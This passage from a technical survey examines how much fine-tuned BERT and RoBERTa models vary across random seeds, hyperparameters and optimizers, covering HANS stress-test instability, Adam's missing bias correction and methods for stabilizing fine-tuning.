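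For BERT-base, the standard deviation between runs was 0.24 points on MNLI and 0.11 on SNLI, but 1.5 on HANS and 3.8 on a test of numerical reasoning. The best and worst runs on the numerical test were about 10 points apart. Some stress tests were almost as stable as the standard ones. The standard deviation was 0.40 points on a version of SNLI that excludes the examples a model can guess from one sentence alone.

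The 1.5 points on HANS is much smaller than the 17 that McCoy's group found for swapped pairs, mostly because Zhou and colleagues report one score averaged over all of HANS. When one category out of six has a standard deviation of 12 points and the others barely vary, the overall score has a standard deviation of about 2, so it doesn't show most of the variation.

A small spread isn't always a good sign either. One of the pre-BERT networks scored 49.9% on HANS with a standard deviation of only 0.15 points. A model that always follows the shortcuts scores 50%, so this network was probably following them in every run.

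Zhou and colleagues also saved each model every 500 training steps. MNLI scores followed a smooth curve, but HANS and numerical scores jumped up and down from one saved version to the next. Part of the difference between two seeds may therefore depend on where training happened to stop. To test this, the team chose the best saved version from each BERT-base run using 80% of HANS, then evaluated it on the remaining 20%. Compared with choosing by MNLI score, this raised the average from 61.6% to 64.3% but barely reduced the standard deviation, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. Engineers therefore cannot remove the variation just by choosing when to stop, even if they have stress-test data.

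### Initial weights and the order of examples

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the effect of the head's initial weights from the effect of the order of the training examples. They drew 25 sets of head weights and 25 orders, and fine-tuned BERT-large with every combination on each of three small GLUE tasks: RTE (inference), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). For the larger SST dataset of film reviews, they used 15 of each. All 2,100 runs otherwise used the same settings.

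The table shows the standard deviation of the validation scores, in points on each task's scale. The last two columns give the average for runs with the same head weights or the same order.

| Task | Training examples | Validation examples | All runs | Same head weights | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 277 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 409 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 1,043 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
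| SST | 67,000 | 873 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two choices matter about equally. The table also shows that fixing only one of them removes less than a tenth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) on RTE and MRPC. Most of the variance therefore comes from the combination, meaning that head weights that work well with one order can do badly with another. Much of it also reflects failed runs, which did little better than always guessing the most common label. On SST, which has far more training data, the standard deviation amounts to two or three of the 873 validation reviews.

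BERT-large's head has only 2,048 weights, about 0.0006% of the total, so it is surprising that their starting values matter. Dodge's group reports that some starting values work well across tasks. One set was the best of 25 on both RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC, and third of 15 on SST.

The statistical evidence for good and bad seeds is weaker than it looks. For each task, the team compared the best and worst sets of head weights, and the best and worst example orders, and found a significant difference in all eight cases. But the best of 25 seeds will look better than the worst even if all of them are equally good. There are 300 ways to pair 25 seeds, so a cautious test would require a p-value below about 0.0002 (0.0005 for the 15 SST seeds). Only two of the eight comparisons pass, head weights on MRPC and example order on SST.

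Dodge's team recommends starting many runs, stopping the unpromising ones early, and keeping the best. Its best RTE run scored 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. However, the team measured that gain on the same 277 examples it used to pick the run.

### Equal scores, different answers

Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many examples, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, measured it in RoBERTa-large, which they fine-tuned with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. For each pair of models, they calculated consistency, the share of examples to which both give the same label, and correct-consistency, the share that both get right. They then averaged each measure over the ten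 pairs of seeds. They also report the "variance" of the scores, but their formula takes a square root, so it gives the standard deviation.

On QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy averaged 92.0% with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, or about 28 of the 40,430 test pairs. But two models gave different answers on 4% of the pairs, or about 1,600. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, the standard deviation was 0.24 points and two models disagreed on 5.2% of the questions. On GLUE's version of RTE, the figures were 0.47 points and 7.2%.

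The scores can be so stable because the disagreements nearly cancel out. On a task with two labels, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right, so the average accuracy of the pair is

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{correct-consistency} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{consistency})$$

For QQP this gives 90.03 + 2.00 = 92.03%, which matches the reported accuracy almost exactly. But some of the study's other figures must be wrong, which makes its consistency results for MRPC and CB unreliable. For MRPC the same calculation gives 56%, but the reported accuracy is 90%. On CB, a small three-label task, the models average 98.8% accuracy, so any two should agree on at least 97.6% of the examples, but the reported consistency is 91.6%.

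The SuperGLUE version of RTE had a standard deviation of 18 points, which suggests that some runs failed there too. On other tasks, replacing a RoBERTa-large model with an equally accurate one trained on the same data should change a few percent of the answers, even on ordinary texts.

### How much of the spread is test noise

A simpler explanation for different scores is that test sets are finite. If each run gets a few borderline examples right by luck, scores will vary even when every model is equally accurate on the whole distribution. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues this for image classifiers, having trained the same network 60,000 times on a standard dataset. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test set in half to check whether the high-scoring runs were really better. The top quarter of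 runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other.

To separate luck from real differences, let $c_i$ be 1 if a run gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise. With $n$ examples, the variance of accuracy between runs has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(c_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j)$$

The first part of the variance in test accuracy comes from independent chance on individual examples, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second part comes from examples that a run tends to get right or wrong together, as would happen if some runs had learned a better rule. Jordan proves that the second part, multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in the models' true accuracy. For the image classifiers, the standard deviation was 0.15 points in test-set accuracy but only 0.03 points in true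 accuracy.

Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC. For BERT-base, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.80 points in test-set accuracy but only 0.21 in true accuracy. The top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so keeping the best seed would gain almost nothing. For BERT-large, the standard deviation was 2.24 points in test-set accuracy and still 2.08 in true accuracy. Dodge's group used BERT-large, so its advice to keep the best run has some basis, though part of the benefit probably comes from avoiding failed runs.

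The published figures are enough to apply the same test to McCoy's hundred copies. If a share $p_i$ of runs gets pair $i$ right, the variance of $c_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and two random runs differ in whether they are right with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Two copies gave different labels to 6.9% of the MNLI pairs, so the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at most half of that, 0.0345. The standard deviation due to luck is then at most

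$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0345}{9815}} \approx 0.0019$$

or 0.19 points. The actual standard deviation can be estimated from the range. In 100 draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are typically about five standard deviations apart, so a range of 1.2 points implies about 0.24. Subtracting the variances leaves about 0.15 points of real difference.

Zhou and colleagues calculated both parts directly for their ten BERT-base runs and got nearly the same answer. The total was 0.24 points, with 0.18 from examples that change independently and 0.16 from examples that change together.

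The usual formula for sampling error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives 0.37 points for MNLI, which is more than the whole observed spread. The formula estimates how far one model's score may be from its true accuracy, not how much scores vary between copies tested on the same pairs. Pairs that every copy gets right, or every copy gets wrong, add nothing to that variation. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) reports the same pattern in other collections of repeatedly trained models.

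For the subject-object swap, even this formula, which gives too high an estimate, accounts for very little of the observed variation. HANS has 30,000 pairs of 30 kinds, or 1,000 of each. At an average accuracy of 19%, the formula gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.81/1000}$, or 1.2 points, while the observed standard deviation is 17 points.

| | MNLI | Subject-object swap |
|---|---|---|
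| Sentence pairs | 9,815 | 1,000 |
| Range over 100 copies | 83.6% to 84.8% | 0% to 66.2% |
| Standard deviation between copies | about 0.24 points | 17 points |
| Due to luck on single pairs, at most | 0.19 points | 1.2 points |
| Real difference, at least | about 0.15 points | about 17 points |

Chance could account for about 60% of the variance on MNLI but less than 1% on the swapped pairs. Jordan's objection therefore holds for ordinary test scores, but it also sharpens the contrast with HANS, because the copies differ less in true MNLI accuracy than in measured accuracy. Jordan found something similar with 1,000 image classifiers. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan says the reason for this difference is unknown.

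Zhou and colleagues attribute the instability on HANS to the similarity of its examples. A model tends to get sentences from the same template right or wrong together, and almost all of the variance comes from this correlation. They recommend building more diverse stress tests. Their finding is compatible with McCoy's explanation, because a model that applies one rule to every swapped sentence will get them all right or all wrong. A more diverse test would have a steadier overall score, but the models would still disagree about swapped sentences. Because the 1,000 pairs are so similar, they measure one difference in behaviour very precisely but give little information about how often such sentences occur in practice or how the models handle other constructions.

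### Newer and larger encoders

Held-out scores remain fairly stable across seeds in newer encoders when there is plenty of training data. *Avey-B* (2026) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, ModernBERT and NeoBERT with ten seeds each. The standard deviations on MNLI were 0.37 and 0.18 points for two ModernBERT models, compared with 0.24 for BERT-base. In *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?* (2026), a version of ModernBERT adapted for search averaged 52.38 on BEIR over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

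Even such small differences can matter when two encoders' scores are close. *TabiBERT* (2025) compares a Turkish encoder based on ModernBERT's design with an older Turkish BERT over five seeds. On natural language inference, the new encoder scored 84.45% (standard deviation 0.13 points) and the older one 84.34% (0.14 points). The difference was not statistically significant, so a single run of each could easily have put either model ahead.

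With less training data or a harder task, held-out scores can vary widely. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten RoBERTa runs on each of several persuasion datasets. On one, accuracy averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 14 points. On another, accuracy was close to 51% in most runs, but recall had a standard deviation of 26 points. Test noise cannot fully explain results like these. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) scored BERT and a multilingual relative on 600,000 reviews, enough to make test noise negligible, and still found substantial differences between runs, though the runs differed in their training examples as well as their seeds. Text generators can be sensitive to the seed too. In an extreme case from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), copies of a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73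 to 0.82.

Larger encoders and encoders with more pretraining do much better on HANS, but it is less clear that their copies fine-tuned with different seeds are more alike. The table gives the means and standard deviations from Zhou and colleagues' ten runs.

| Encoder | MNLI | HANS | Numerical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.7 ± 0.24 | 62.3 ± 1.5 | 39.0 ± 3.8 |
| BERT-large | 86.6 ± 0.17 | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 49.6 ± 4.2 |
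| RoBERTa-base | 87.6 ± 0.12 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 52.8 ± 3.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 ± 0.17 | 75.9 ± 1.0 | 61.3 ± 5.3 |

RoBERTa's spread on HANS looks smaller than BERT's, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% intervals for the standard deviation are about 1.0 to 2.8 points for BERT-base and 0.7 to 1.8 for RoBERTa-large, so the true values could be equal. On numerical reasoning, the most accurate of the four models also had the largest spread. HANS still isn't easy for RoBERTa-large. If it gets nearly all the entailment pairs right, as BERT-base does, its overall score of 76% means it gets only a little over half of the non-entailment pairs right.

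A more recent repetition found no evidence that the spread has shrunk. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI with three seeds each, as a baseline for methods of removing shortcuts. The standard deviations on HANS were 1.7 points for BERT and 1.4 for RoBERTa, slightly above those in the table. On the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap, BERT averaged 9.5% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, close to the 12 that McCoy's group found. With only three runs, however, the true standard deviation could be half as large or six times as large. Published repetitions for ModernBERT and other recent designs mostly cover held-out tests, so it is still unclear how much their copies differ on HANS.

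## Changing the fine-tuning hyperparameters

The seed experiments used the same hyperparameters for every copy of an encoder. Changing the learning rate, the optimizer or the number of epochs can make training fail, which the engineer notices because the held-out score drops. It can also change the model's answers on other kinds of text without changing the held-out score, which only a stress test will reveal.

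### Why some runs fail

*On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) investigated the failed runs that Dodge's group and others had reported, in which the model does no better than guessing the most common label. Researchers usually blamed these failures on either small datasets or catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning destroys what the encoder learned in pretraining. Mosbach's team tested both explanations on BERT-large.

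The failed models had become worse at predicting hidden words, but restoring the pretrained weights of about 10 of the 24 layers, those nearest the output, was often enough to recover this ability. The failed models had not learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.69, the loss of a model that gives each of two labels a probability of 50%. Forgetting therefore looks like a by-product of failed training rather than its cause.

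To test the effect of dataset size, the team cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned on each with 25 seeds. Many runs failed with the usual three epochs of training. When the team trained for as many steps as the full dataset would have required, only one of the 75 runs failed. For QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, this meant going through the 1,000 examples more than 300 times. Accuracy was lower than with the full data, but the runs were about as stable. Small datasets seem to cause failures mainly because three epochs on them amount to very few training steps.

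The failed runs had vanishing gradients. The optimizer uses gradients to set the direction and size of each weight's adjustment. In a failed run on RTE, the gradients were large in the top layers and close to zero in the lower ones, so most of the encoder barely changed. A successful run also began with small gradients, but they started to grow after about 70 steps and ended up nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run. A map of the training loss around the pretrained weights showed that the two runs had ended in separate valleys with a ridge between them, and that the failed run's valley had a higher loss.

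### The missing correction in Adam

Much of the trouble comes from one omitted line of code. BERT's optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average $m_t$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v_t$ of its square. At step $t$, it changes the weight by

$$-\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Both averages start at zero and are too low at first. The average of the squares takes much longer to catch up, so the optimizer divides by too small a number and takes steps that are too large. The original Adam algorithm corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate by

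$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Devlin and colleagues left this bias correction out, and widely used software libraries copied their version. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, identified the omission as a main cause of failed runs at about the same time as Mosbach's team.

The correction matters more on small datasets because training takes fewer steps. With batches of 16, three epochs of RTE take 468 steps. Engineers normally use a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from zero to its peak over the first 10% of steps, here about 47. The correction factor at step 47 is 0.22, so uncorrected steps are 4.6 times as large as corrected ones when the learning rate reaches its peak. Omitting the correction therefore largely undoes the warm-up. If training lasts 20 epochs, the warm-up lasts 312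 steps, and by then uncorrected steps are 1.9 times as large as corrected ones. On MNLI, three epochs take about 74,000 steps, and the factor is within 1% of 1 after the first 5,000.

The experimental results fit this arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds on each of four small tasks, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs had an accuracy below 55%, close to guessing. With it, results varied much less across seeds on all four tasks. On the full MNLI dataset, the correction neither helped nor hurt.

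### Longer training and new top layers

Mosbach and colleagues then fine-tuned 450 copies of BERT-large on RTE, using 25 seeds for each of 18 combinations of learning rate, number of epochs (3, 10 or 20) and whether bias correction was used. With only three epochs, leaving out the correction clearly lowered accuracy. With the correction, higher learning rates also worked. Combining the correction with longer training gave the best results, and development-set accuracy did not fall even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001.

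For small datasets, they recommend training for 20 epochs using Adam with bias correction and a learning rate that warms up to 0.00002 over the first 10% of steps, then declines linearly to zero. The table compares this recipe with Devlin's original settings and with mixout, an earlier method that randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training. It gives means and standard deviations over 25 seeds, in points on each task's scale.

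| Method | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings, 3 epochs | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
| Mixout | 65.3 ± 7.9 | 87.8 ± 3.8 | 51.9 ± 20.9 |
| Recommended recipe, 20 epochs | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

The RTE column shows why a standard deviation can mislead. Always guessing the most common label scores 53% on RTE, so most runs with the original settings must have failed. Their scores are close together because they failed in the same way. Mixout has a larger standard deviation because more of its runs succeeded.

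The standard deviation of 2.7 points that remains on RTE with the recipe may not mean much either. Mosbach et al. interpret it as real differences in how well the models generalize, since runs with nearly the same training loss had different development scores. But the development set has only 278 pairs, so at 67% accuracy, chance on individual pairs could by itself produce a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points.

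Zhang's group found another remedy, which was to give new random weights to the top one to six layers, and to the small layer that computes the pooled vector, before fine-tuning. The top layers of a pretrained encoder are specialized for predicting hidden words, which may make them a poor starting point for other tasks. The table shows test scores over 20 seeds, all with the corrected Adam. The last row uses a sample of 1,000 MNLI examples.

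| Task | 3 epochs | 3 epochs, new top layers | Longer training | Longer training, new top layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 72.6 ± 1.6 | 72.3 ± 1.9 | 73.1 ± 1.3 |
| CoLA | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 63.9 ± 1.9 | 62.4 ± 1.7 | 61.9 ± 2.3 |
| MNLI sample | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |

Training longer and replacing the top layers with new ones each help a lot on the MNLI sample, but doing both adds little. Neither makes results on CoLA more stable. The best number of layers to replace varies by task, and replacing too many discards useful general knowledge.

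Engineers can therefore prevent most failed runs, and they can check whether they have succeeded by looking at the held-out score. But these experiments measured success only on held-out data from the same small tasks, so they do not show whether the stabilized copies would agree on a test like HANS.

### More epochs at the same score

Fine-tuning for more epochs can improve accuracy on a stress test even after held-out accuracy has levelled off. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 epochs and tested it after each one. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, the usual stopping point, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The same happened with QQP and PAWS, a stress test of question pairs that share their words but differ in meaning,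 such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?".

The final models averaged 84.5% on MNLI and 62.5% on HANS, compared with 84.0% and 53.8% for the BERT model in the first HANS study. The two teams used different software, so the epoch-by-epoch curves are better evidence for the effect of longer training than this comparison. On PAWS, the final models scored only 36.1%, compared with 33.5% in earlier work.

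Tu and colleagues attribute the gains to the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. (McCoy's team had found 261, presumably because it matched words differently.) A model learns such rare examples slowly. On non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap, the training loss took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Development accuracy on these pairs kept improving until about epoch 10, whereas average accuracy had stopped improving by about epoch 5.

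The team tested the explanation by removing non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the highest overlap. After the team removed 6.4%, most of the encoders performed near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. So models learn to resist the shortcut from the high-overlap pairs, and a model that stops training after three epochs has not finished learning from them.

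Even after longer training, scores still varied across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on MNLI and 3.4 on HANS. An engineer who stops training when the MNLI score stops rising will get a weaker model on HANS, but training longer still won't let them predict how well a particular copy will do.

### Optimizers compared at equal accuracy

Adam is an adaptive optimizer, which means it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, with or without momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. If $\epsilon$ in Adam's formula is very large, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum.

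Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared five optimizers on shifted tests, using more than 20,000 models. They kept $\epsilon$ in the range where Adam remains adaptive and tuned each optimizer's settings by ordinary validation accuracy. Most of the tasks involved images, but two used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the shifted test uses comments that mention particular demographic groups. In the Amazon task, it predicts a product rating from a review, and the score is the tenth-percentile accuracy across reviewers. The table gives each optimizer's best accuracy under shift.

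| Optimizer | Adaptive | CivilComments | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | No | 51.7% | 52.0% |
| SGD with momentum | No | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | No | 60.1% | 54.7% |
| RMSProp | Yes | 45.4% | 53.3% |
| Adam | Yes | 46.8% | 52.0% |

On CivilComments, the two optimizer families had similar accuracy on ordinary validation data, but the best momentum method beat Adam by 13 points under shift. The differences on Amazon are tiny. All the Amazon scores are multiples of 1/75, which suggests that the reviewer wrote 75 reviews and that the best and worst optimizers differ on two of them.

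These figures are optimistic for every optimizer, because the team picked the best models using the shifted data. For a fairer comparison, the team also grouped models by ordinary accuracy and compared momentum SGD with Adam within each group. Among the most accurate models, momentum SGD did better under shift on 11 of 12 tasks. The groups are coarse, though, each spanning about ten percentage points.

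The exception was a task with coloured digits, in which colour predicts the label during training but predicts the opposite label in the test. Adam reached 74% there and plain SGD 34%. Naganuma and colleagues think that Adam memorized the noisy training labels and so failed to learn the colour shortcut, which helped it in the test. An optimizer that is safer on most shifts can thus be worse on a particular one. Engineers generally fine-tune encoders with Adam or AdamW, and results from two tasks with one small encoder are not much reason to switch to SGD.

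Cortesi and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison at equal error, although they studied forecasts of share-price volatility rather than language. In one case, they trained two simple networks from the same initial weights, one with SGD and the other with Adam. The networks' typical errors differed by only 0.00002, but the typical distance between their forecasts was 0.06 on the same scale. When the team used the forecasts to rank shares, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns. Changing the optimizer had more effect than repeating a run in every comparison except one, which was between Adam and a newer method, Muon, in a transformer. BERT is also a transformer, so the effect on encoders could be smaller than the other results suggest.

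None of these experiments isolates the effect of the learning rate or the batch size. Tu and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, and Naganuma's group tuned the settings of each optimizer together. It is still largely unknown how much the learning rate or the batch size changes an encoder's behaviour on stress tests when held-out accuracy stays the same.

### Methods for stabilizing fine-tuning

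Several methods change the training procedure to reduce variation between runs. At each step, Mixout resets each weight to its pretrained value with a fixed probability. A related method moves each weight slightly back towards its pretrained value after every step. Both are based on the idea that runs vary because the encoder moves too far from its pretrained weights.

Noise-stability regularization works on the encoder's layers instead. Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, had noticed that a small disturbance in BERT's lower layers fades at first but becomes erratic near the top. Their method adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the input $x^b$ of a low layer $b$ and penalizes the resulting change in the output of each later layer $r$:

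$$\sum_{r \ge b} \lambda_r\, \lVert f^{b,r}(x^b + \varepsilon) - f^{b,r}(x^b) \rVert^2$$

Here $f^{b,r}$ is the part of the encoder from layer $b$ to layer $r$, and $\lambda_r$ sets the strength of the penalty. Over 25 seeds, the method raised BERT-large's average on RTE from 70.1% to 73.3% and reduced the standard deviation from 1.84 to 1.55 points. On MRPC, the standard deviation fell from 0.92 to 0.56. The team's results for RTE show a smaller standard deviation, 1.29, for a penalty that keeps weights near their pretrained values, although the team describes its own method as the most stable on every task.

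Some of these gains may only make up for the missing correction in Adam. Zhang and colleagues retested mixout and the pull towards pretrained weights with the correction in place, and most of the published benefit disappeared. The pull made no noticeable difference, and mixout helped on only some tasks. Of the methods they retested, only fine-tuning on MNLI before the small task helped consistently. It raised RTE from 69.5% to 81.8% but requires a large extra set of labelled examples. Hua and colleagues used Adam without the correction, so their method still needs to be retested with it. Their ordinary runs were already quite stable, perhaps because they started from a different pretrained version of BERT-large.

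Other methods combine several models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa-large on five samples of the training data with five seeds each (*Two-Stage Fine-Tuning for Improved Bias and Variance for Large Pretrained Language Models*). The seed contributed more to the variance of the predictions than the sample did, about five times as much on RTE. They then combined the predictions of five models by voting. The 95% margin for the average score fell from 12.4 points to 0.5 on COPA, a small reasoning task where some single models had probably failed, but rose slightly on BoolQ, from 0.3 to 0.5, and on RTE, from 0.9 to 1.1. *Fighting Randomness with Randomness* (2024) compared many methods for reducing variance on RoBERTa and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Ensembles reduced the spread fairly consistently, while most other methods often did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

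All of these results concern held-out scores. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) also looked at stress tests in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* They studied stochastic weight averaging, which averages weights from different points in a single training run as a low-compute substitute for an ensemble. They fine-tuned ALBERT-large on film reviews with ten seeds, once normally and once with averaging from the third epoch. They then tested the models with CheckList, a collection of small behavioural tests. One of these replaces a person's name in a review and checks that the predicted sentiment stays the same.

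To see whether the models made the same mistakes, the team used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table leaves out one seed that did much worse than the others, with or without averaging.

| Test | Kappa, ordinary runs | Kappa, weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out film reviews | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Negated positive sentences | 0.03 | 0.02 |
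| Negated positive sentences with neutral words inserted | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Feelings that suit or do not suit a film's genre | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Changed neutral words | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Changed names | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Averaging slightly reduced the error rate on most tests, but the models still made largely different mistakes. The main exception was the genre test, where they shared the mistake of treating "terrifying" as criticism of a horror film. On negation, most seeds improved while two became clearly worse. Averaging did not make the held-out scores more alike either. Their standard deviation across the same nine seeds was 0.32 points without averaging and 0.47 with it, although on 872 reviews that difference could easily be chance. The method had looked more promising after the first five seeds, when kappa on the held-out reviews, excluding the outlier, had risen from 0.23 to 0.36. Most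 of that gain disappeared when the team added five more seeds.

Researchers usually judge these methods by the standard deviation of scores, which would also miss much of the disagreement. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) reassessed mixout and similar methods with seven measures of instability. The measures did not always give consistent results, and they were less consistent when the models were more stable. Du and Nguyen recommend using several measures, especially when no failed runs remain.

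### Measuring sensitivity to hyperparameters

Researchers often say that one kind of model is more sensitive to hyperparameters than another without defining sensitivity. *Quantifying the Hyperparameter Sensitivity of Neural Networks for Character-level Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Wiemerslage, Gorman and von der Wense, 2024) defines it in two ways. Performance-based sensitivity is high when few of the settings in a random search come close to the best result. Similarity-based sensitivity is high when small changes in the settings cause large changes in the result.

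The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes two encoders, X and Y, with five learning rates each and gets these invented accuracies:

| Learning rate | Encoder X | Encoder Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 78% | 86% |
| 0.00002 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.00003 | 82% | 86% |
| 0.00004 | 84% | 83% |
| 0.00005 | 86% | 86% |
| **Settings within 1 point of the best** | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
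| **Average change between neighbouring settings** | 2 points | 3 points |

X is more sensitive in the performance-based sense because only one setting in five works well, while Y is more sensitive in the similarity-based sense because its accuracy jumps up and down. Y is therefore easier to tune by trying settings at random, but X is more predictable for someone adjusting the learning rate step by step.

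Neighbouring settings are harder to define when several hyperparameters vary. Wiemerslage and colleagues rank the runs by each hyperparameter, average each run's ranks, and sort the runs by that average. This is crude, since a run with a high learning rate and small batches can end up next to one with a low learning rate and large batches.

They applied the measures to transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, training both from scratch to inflect words and predict pronunciations. Each search tried 200 random settings. On inflection, 30% of the transformer's settings came within a point of the best, compared with 45% for the LSTM. Accuracy also differed about twice as much between neighbouring transformer runs as between neighbouring LSTM runs. Batch size, which researchers often single out as a problem for transformers, mattered no more than the hyperparameters as a whole. The team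 trained each setting only once, so some of the difference between neighbours may be ordinary variation between runs.

Both definitions depend on the score used. Between the third and tenth epochs, BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI is insensitive to the length of training, but its accuracy on HANS is quite sensitive to it. An engineer who measures sensitivity only on the held-out test set will conclude that the number of epochs hardly matters, and will probably stop at three to save compute.

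## Repeating and changing the pretraining

In nearly all the experiments so far, every copy of an encoder started from the same published weights. Repeating the pretraining as well takes far more computation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) needed about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized chips to pretrain BERT-base once, whereas a fine-tuning run takes at most an hour on one chip. Far fewer researchers have repeated the pretraining, but their experiments cover the stage that determines what all the fine-tuned copies have in common.

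### When a changed embedding changes the label

The simplest case is a linear classifier on top of a frozen encoder, meaning one whose weights stay fixed while the classifier learns. With two labels, the classifier computes $w \cdot h + b$ from the embedding $h$ and answers "entailment" if the result is positive. If a different encoder gives the same text the embedding $h + d$, the result becomes

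$$w \cdot (h + d) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot d$$

The label flips only if $w \cdot d$ has the opposite sign to the margin, $w \cdot h + b$, and is larger in absolute value. Texts with a small margin lie near the boundary between the labels, so their labels flip first.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and let $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -1$. The table gives the result for two invented texts before and after two different changes.

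| Text | $h$ | Original result | After $d = (-0.3,\ 0.1)$ | After $d = (-0.3,\ 0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The first change flips the label of text B but not text A. The second is twice as long but flips neither label, because it runs parallel to the boundary. In 768 dimensions, most directions are nearly parallel to any given boundary, so a change in a random direction typically moves the embedding towards or away from the boundary by only about 1/28 of the change's length ($1/\sqrt{768}$). Two encoders can therefore give quite different embeddings and still agree on the labels of most texts.

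The calculation assumes that the classifier stays the same, which is rarely true after a new pretraining. The dimensions of two separately pretrained encoders don't correspond to each other, so an engineer has to train a new classifier with its own $w'$ and $b'$. When the engineer fine-tunes the whole encoder, $d$ also depends on what fine-tuning did to the weights below. The full change in the result is

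$$w \cdot d + (w' - w) \cdot (h + d) + (b' - b)$$

Fine-tuning constrains this sum to be small, or at least harmless, only on texts like the training examples. A sentence pair with its subject and object swapped can therefore lie far on the "entailment" side of the decision boundary in one model and far on the other side in another, so the predictions that change between models in a stress test need not be the ones near the boundary.

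### Five pretrainings and a hundred fine-tuned models

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times on the same Wikipedia and book text, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each encoder 20 times for each task, producing 100 models per task.

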